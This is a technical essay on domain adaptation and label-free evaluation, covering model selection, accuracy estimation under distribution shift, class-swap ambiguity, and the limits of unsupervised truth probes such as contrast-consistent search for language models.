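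Part of that advantage may come from the unlabelled target images, which neither baseline used. The task also suits selection unusually well, since it has two classes and two obvious rules. With 126 classes in 63 similar pairs, any of which may be swapped, there are $2^{63}$ possible alignments. A few heads can't cover them, so a developer who only selects a head will probably have to accept some misplaced pairs. Labels in the training loss can correct each pair separately.

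Fine-tuning the last layer can also correct individual mismatched pairs of classes, as long as the encoder keeps the target classes apart. If the encoder maps target swans to the same place as source geese, the new last layer only has to relabel that group as swans. But if the encoder mixes target swans with target geese, no last layer can separate them, and the developer has to retrain the encoder.

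### How many target labels "unsupervised" results use

Unsupervised adaptation also requires the developer to choose an algorithm, its settings and when to stop training. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim examined 49 conference papers. Of the 35 with official code, 30 selected models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels. Six papers reported using a particular label-free score, but the code for five of them also used target labels. Published accuracies for such methods therefore often show what an algorithm can achieve when tuned with many target labels.

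When the three researchers replaced those labels with label-free scores, accuracy fell sharply. One score is higher when predictions are confident on each image and varied across the target. Over 11 adaptation tasks, the models selected with it averaged 68.7% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for models selected with target labels. This was after the researchers had discarded every model that fell below 98% of the unadapted network's source accuracy. Another score is higher when target features have many close neighbours. On tasks with 31 classes, the models selected with it had an accuracy of 3.2%. Guessing would give the same accuracy, and so would putting every target image into one class.

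Results were better in a larger benchmark, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022), which scored a million snapshots from ten algorithms. With the best score for each algorithm, selection without target labels lost between 1.7 and 6.3 points on average, but the losses varied a lot. On DomainNet, the MCC algorithm averaged 61.6% when its models were selected with target labels and 60.9% without them. DANN fell from 57.2% to 50.3% because its best score, source accuracy, was repeatedly highest for the unadapted network.

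They also needed target labels to find out which score suits which algorithm, so a developer who follows their advice relies on labels from other problems. When adapting from plain to coloured digits, a test they left out when choosing the pairings, three of the ten algorithms ended up between 18% and 25%, compared with 57.6% for the unadapted network. *SALUDA* (2023) reports a more encouraging result on laser scans of streets, where all three label-free scores it tried selected usable models, though selecting by source accuracy gave the poorest choice.

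None of these scores would reveal that a model had swapped swans and geese. Source accuracy doesn't involve the target images. Scores based on confidence stay the same when two classes are swapped. The score that worked best for MCC measures whether images with similar features get the same predicted class, so it stays the same too. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) also lists MMD and CORAL as selection scores, but these distances are equal for the correct and swapped alignments. The scores can be useful when the bad models in the pool fail in other ways, such as merging many classes into one.

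Xiong and colleagues combine many scores. They use each score to pick one snapshot per algorithm, then average the predictions of the picked models to get a provisional label for each target image. The developer then chooses the snapshot that agrees best with these provisional labels. Over seven tasks on brain scans and chest X-rays, this gave an average accuracy of 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single score and 90.8% for selection with target labels. The 90.8% is slightly too high because the same labels were used to choose the model and to measure its accuracy. Agreement helps when the models make different mistakes. If most of them have swapped the same two classes, the provisional labels will have the same swap, and the procedure will favour a model that makes it.

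Each task had about 1,350 snapshots, too many to search from scratch with a few real labels. As with the digit pairs, 40 labels would measure accuracy too roughly to separate similar candidates, and much of the winner's lead would be due to luck. It would probably be better to use label-free scores to cut the pool to a few candidates, then label images on which those candidates disagree.

Musgrave and colleagues argue that a developer who has any target labels should train on them rather than use them for validation. In Saito and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-34, two more training labels per class raised the accuracy of the minimax entropy method from 66.4% to 68.9%. But these runs still relied on separate validation labels. Without them, the developer would have to use a label-free score to decide when to stop training.

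### What pretraining adds

Pretraining on a large general collection gives the network a better starting point. With one label per class on DomainNet, plain entropy minimisation scored 11 points below the unadapted network with AlexNet but 6 points above it with ResNet-34. Saito and colleagues suggest that ResNet's pretrained features separate the classes better and that its normalisation layers already partly align the domains. VGG was also pretrained on ImageNet but lost 14 points, so pretraining alone doesn't prevent the drop.

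Vision-language models such as CLIP provide information about the classes themselves. They learn from captioned images to place each image near its matching text, and can then classify a new image by comparing it with the class names. To swap swans and geese, the model would have to place pictures of swans closer to the word "goose" than to "swan". The captions act somewhat like labels from many domains.

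These labels help only where the captions cover something like the target. If the pretraining data include captioned sketches of swans, those are evidence against the swap in a new collection of sketches. But suppose a new type of scanner may or may not reverse its scale, and no captioned image comes from it. Then the pretraining data and everything else the developer has are the same in both worlds, so the two-worlds argument still applies. Pretraining can make the wrong alignment rarer in practice, but it can't rule it out for every target.

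Suppose a pretrained model labels 45% of the images in a cluster of swans "swan" and 40% "goose", and the developer names the cluster after the most common label. With 100 images the name is wrong about 29% of the time, and with 1,000 about 4%. If the model instead labels 40% "swan" and 45% "goose", adding images makes the wrong name more likely. Methods that train a model on its own predictions can fail in the same way. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes several of these methods and notes that pretrained vision-language models can still perform worse when the distribution shifts.

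Similar and rare classes are the most likely to go wrong. *SemiDAViL* (2025), on labelling every pixel of an image, observes that earlier semi-supervised methods often confuse similar-looking classes when target labels are few, so it starts from CLIP's image encoder. In medical images, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, find that rare classes are the worst affected when labels are very scarce. They use the class descriptions to propose labels for the unlabelled images, and report that this at least halves the labelling effort. If the descriptions lead the model to systematically confuse two diseases, the proposed labels will repeat the mistake, and a few confirmed diagnoses of each disease will help more than many additional unlabelled scans.

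## Judging whether a model works on a new distribution

A developer with an adapted model still has to decide whether it is accurate enough to use. Estimating its accuracy from unlabelled target inputs would save a lot of effort, but tied alignments make this difficult too.

### The tie in evaluation

In the two worlds of the scanner example, the target readings are the same but the diagnoses are opposite. A classifier with accuracy $a$ in one world therefore has accuracy $1-a$ in the other. Any estimate $\hat a$ that the developer computes without target labels has the same value in both, and

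$$|\hat a - a| + |\hat a - (1-a)| \ge |2a - 1|.$$

So in at least one world the estimate is wrong by $|a - 1/2|$ or more. For the classifier that follows the shift, this error is at least 47.7 percentage points, and always answering "50%" is never off by more than that. A guaranteed lower bound on accuracy doesn't help either, because it must hold in both worlds and so can't exceed 2.3%.

The developer can still know the accuracy of a few classifiers. The rule "everyone is diseased" is right for half the patients in both worlds, so its accuracy is known without diagnosing anyone. But Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the source data and target inputs identify the accuracy of every classifier only if they identify $P_T(y \mid x)$ itself. If two versions of $P_T(y \mid x)$ both fit the data, some classifier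 predicts, wherever they differ, a class that is less likely under the first version than under the second. Its error is higher under the first version, and the data can't show which error is the true one. In general, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier.

So no single method works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues show this with normal distributions, and the earlier dark-spot scans show it too. Suppose half the patients at the first hospital are sick, and a classifier that calls a patient sick when the scan has a spot is 75% accurate there. At the second hospital, 40% of scans have a spot. From the same data, we can correctly calculate that the classifier's accuracy at the second hospital is 75.8% under covariate shift and 72% under label shift.

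*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends the argument to models that return a set of possible classes. In the scanner example, suppose the set must contain the right class for at least 90% of the patients of each class, in both worlds. In the cluster at 12, at least 90% of the sets must include "diseased" to meet this requirement in world A, and at least 90% must include "healthy" to meet it in world B. So at least 80% of the sets contain both classes and are useless for diagnosis.

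### Estimates from confidence and agreement

In real problems, the possible worlds often differ less. For example, if a network might have swapped only the swans and geese, its possible accuracies are nearly the same, so a label-free estimate can still be good. Several label-free methods do well on standard benchmarks.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence to estimate a network's error on target inputs. Using labelled source examples kept out of training, the developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of examples below it equals the network's error rate on those examples. The share of target inputs below the same threshold is the estimated target error. For example, suppose the network is wrong on 10% of the source examples and 10% of them have a confidence below 0.7. If 25% of target inputs also have a confidence below 0.7, the estimated target error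 is 25%.

The method can estimate accuracy even if its threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. On the source, there are as many high-confidence mistakes as low-confidence correct answers, and the method assumes that the same is true on the target. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds for a simple model in which a classifier relies partly on a misleading feature. Suppose that feature points the wrong way for 10% of source inputs, and the classifier gets 30% of those wrong and everything else right. Its error is 3%, and 30% of the misleading inputs fall below the threshold. If misleading inputs make up 60% of the target, the error and the share below the threshold both rise to 18%. But if the reliable feature has a narrower range in the target, the method overestimates accuracy.

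Another method trains two networks on the same data from different random starts and estimates their error as the share of target inputs on which they disagree. Suppose a share $q$ of all networks trained this way would call a certain reading diseased, and the same share of patients with that reading have the disease. Two random networks then disagree about the reading with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is also the probability that a random network is wrong about a random patient with that reading. The method therefore relies on the share of networks predicting each class matching the true class frequencies on the target, at least on average.

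The table gives the average gap Garg and colleagues found between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The average confidence method uses the network's mean confidence as the estimate of its accuracy.

| Target data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, collected again | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
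| MNIST to other digit sets | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| 17 classes of living things, with new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| 26 classes of objects, with new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence is the most accurate in every row, but an error of 18 points is too large for most deployment decisions. All three methods did badly when the target contained subtypes of a class that were missing from the training data, which is a common reason for wanting an estimate.

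*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses a collection of networks. When the developer plots how often pairs of networks agree on the target against how often they agree on the source, the points often lie close to a line. The networks' accuracies tend to follow nearly the same line, so the developer can fit it without target labels and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy. If the agreement points don't form a line, the developer knows not to use the method. The paper reports better estimates than earlier methods, but doesn't claim that the pattern is universal.

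### A bound from a rival classifier

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. For a classifier $h$ and a rival $h'$, they define the disagreement discrepancy

$$\Delta(h,h') = P_T(h \neq h') - P_S(h \neq h').$$

If $h'$ were the true labelling, $\Delta$ would be exactly the increase in error from source to target. The developer doesn't know the true labelling, so they train a rival, called the critic, to agree with $h$ on the source and disagree with it on the target as much as possible. The method assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true labelling's. With $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target examples and estimates $\hat e_S$ and $\hat\Delta$ from these samples, the bound

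$$e_T(h) \le \hat e_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}$$

then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 examples from each domain and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is 3.4 percentage points. With only 68 target examples it is at least 18.

This resembles the divergence $d$ from the earlier error bounds, but $d$ covers every pair of candidates, and here one of the pair is always the classifier the developer wants to use. The critic must also be a linear function of the network's features or of its final class scores. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the true labels don't depend on which classifier the developer trained, so those labels are unlikely to be the worst possible ones for it.

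Their tests on 11 image datasets included networks trained with adversarial methods such as DANN and networks trained in other ways.

| | Thresholded confidence | Critic on final scores | Critic on all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap from the true error, other training | 6.7 points | 15.0 points | 28.1 points |
| True error within the predicted limit, other training | 30% of cases | 99% | 100% |
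| Average gap from the true error, adversarial training | 8.4 points | 9.4 points | 19.2 points |
| True error within the predicted limit, adversarial training | 18% of cases | 75% | 100% |

So the bound is much safer than the estimates but much looser. Rosenfeld and Garg expected the drop to 75%. Checking whether $h$ and the critic agree on an input lets one guess its domain with accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$. Adversarial training makes the domains hard to tell apart, so it pushes $\Delta$ towards 0 whether or not the classes are aligned.

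### What the methods give under anti-alignment

We can work out each method's result in the balanced scanner example, ignoring sampling error. The agreement method's two classifiers use the same alignment and nearly the same threshold.

| | No alignment | Shift, $t-10$ | Reflection, $10-t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Thresholded confidence | 100% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
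| Agreement of two classifiers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lower limit from a critic | 47.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Without alignment, the source classifier labels every target reading diseased with near certainty, so the first two methods give misleading results. The critic does much better because it can label every reading healthy. That contradicts the classifier on half the source and all of the target, so $\Delta$ is 50%.

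After either alignment, the mapped target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs. The same share of inputs therefore falls below any confidence threshold in both domains, and $\Delta$ is 0 for every critic, so both methods return the source accuracy. Measuring agreement between two classifiers would reveal the tie only if one had learned the shift and the other the reflection. They would then disagree about every reading, so the developer would at least know that something was wrong, but the estimated error would be 100% for both classifiers, when the true error is 2% for one and 98% for the other.

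Rosenfeld and Garg accept that labels could be completely reversed but consider this unlikely, since nobody seems to observe an accuracy of exactly 0%. This argument is reasonable for networks trained on the source alone, but weaker for a model trained by searching for an alignment, because the search can reverse the classes, as Vega and Greiner's did for the digits 2 and 7.

### Contrast-consistent search

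The same tie occurs in attempts to find out what a language model knows. A language model learns to predict text, so it may repeat a common misconception even if its activations, the numbers it computes internally, contain information about the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to extract this information without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

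1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and do the same for "No", so that the two groups no longer differ simply because of their last word.
3. Apply a probe, here a linear function whose output is squeezed between 0 and 1. Its outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$ should be the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" statements are true.
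4. Adjust the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the evasive answer of 0.5 for both.

Now reverse the probe, so that every output $p$ becomes $1-p$. This only changes the signs of the linear function, so the search can reach the reversed probe as easily as the original. The first term stays the same, and so does the second whenever $p^+ + p^- = 1$. (When the sum differs from 1, the original loss slightly favours low outputs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, correct this with a symmetric version, for which the tie is exact. The bias has nothing to do with which statements are true.)

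Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't determine which direction means "true". In their tests they used labels to compute the accuracy for both directions and reported the higher one, which can never be below 50%. On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Choosing the direction takes few labels, though. At an accuracy of 71.2%, a majority vote over fifteen labelled questions would pick the right direction about 96% of the time.

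They also describe a way to choose the direction without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. In principle, this lets the developer tell which side is true, because swapping true and false would also swap the roles of "and" and "or". The developer must know what these words mean and assume that the model represents them correctly.

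### Other features that satisfy the loss

Choosing a direction helps only if the probe has found truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any assignment of yes or no answers to the questions gives zero loss if the probe outputs 1 for the statement that matches the assigned answer and 0 for the other. With $N$ questions, $2^N$ assignments therefore tie. A linear probe can't express all of them, so the result depends on which features stand out in the activations.

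Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting features. In one test, they ended each film review with either "banana" or "shed", chosen at random. The label-free methods then detected which word had been added, and their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%. In another test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the reviewer's. The researchers note that the probes may only have detected whether the word in her opinion matched the last word of the statement. A model trained to follow instructions was less affected by the original prompt, but it gave similar results when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

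One reply, from Burns in 2022, is that a model has only a few truth-like features, so we could list them and pick out its own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are few, because predicting internet text requires representing the beliefs of many people and groups. A long list need not be a problem in itself, since the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of its length. But a label helps only if the candidates give different answers to the question. To separate the truth from what experts believe, we would need the right answers to questions that experts get wrong.

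*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately to remove distracting features. This helps only if knowledge is the most prominent feature that remains.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports much stronger results with a different method. It searches for a logically consistent set of labels that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Unlike CCS, this method uses labels whose meaning the model has already learned from text, which probably helps it avoid swapping true and false.

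Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of such methods on harder data. They prompted for either the accuracy of a political statement or the political side it favoured, and most methods found the political side in both cases. In other tests, 99% or 100% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, or the training set mixed maths problems with political questions that have no correct answer. No method did well reliably. Combining several probes, or adding labels from easier tasks, helped only partly. For the label-free probes, they still chose the direction with the higher AUROC, and computing AUROC requires the true answers.

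### Choosing a model and certifying it

Ruling out a class swap takes far fewer labels than showing that a model is accurate. Suppose the developer labels five random target patients and the classifier is right about all of them. If the classes were swapped and accuracy were 2.3%, the chance of this would be about six in a billion. Even at 20% accuracy, it would be only about one in 3,000.

But a mediocre classifier could easily do it. One with accuracy $a$ gets $n$ out of $n$ right with probability $a^n$, so at 95% confidence a perfect score supports only

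$$a \ge 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For five labels this is 55%, and for thirty it is 90%. The next table gives the number of random labels needed to support a given accuracy at 95% confidence.

| Accuracy to support | No mistakes | One mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

A good classifier can fail such a test. The scanner classifier, with a true accuracy of 97.7%, gets thirty out of thirty right only half the time. To have a 90% chance of showing that its accuracy is above 95%, the developer would need about 400 labels and a test that allows some mistakes. They should fix the number of labels in advance, because someone who keeps labelling until they see a long run of correct answers will eventually get one by luck.

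The labels used to choose a model shouldn't also be used to certify it. If 1,000 candidates all guess at random between two classes, about 31 of them will get five out of five right. A perfect score on thirty labels supports an accuracy of 90% if only one model was tested, but a simple correction for picking the best of ten lowers this to 84%. Labels for inputs on which the candidates disagree work very well for choosing between them, but they don't measure accuracy on the target as a whole, so certification needs a separate random sample from the target.

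Before deployment, a developer could use a few well-chosen labels to rule out a swap and a larger random sample to measure accuracy. Even that sample may miss a problem in a small group. A random sample of 30 slides would include none of the rare tissue type from the earlier example (2% of slides) 55% of the time. The developer has to sample a group separately if mistakes in it would be serious.

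The audit result applies only to the distribution that supplied the sample. If a software update reverses the second scanner's scale, world A becomes world B, and accuracy falls from 97.7% to 2.3% while every label-free monitor stays unchanged. One new diagnosis would probably expose this, but smaller drops are harder to detect. If the developer labels thirty new patients and raises an alarm at three or more mistakes, a classifier whose accuracy has fallen to 90% triggers the alarm 59% of the time, and one that is still 97.7% accurate triggers it 3% of the time. Label-free monitors are still worth running because they take little effort to run and can detect changes in the inputs, but a change of equipment or patients calls for a new audit even if the monitors stay unchanged.

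A truth probe may be impossible to audit on the questions it is meant for, because people can't answer them. We can check it on questions that people can answer, but moving to the harder questions is a further distribution shift. Even a perfect score on the easier questions doesn't show that the probe still tracks the truth on the harder ones.
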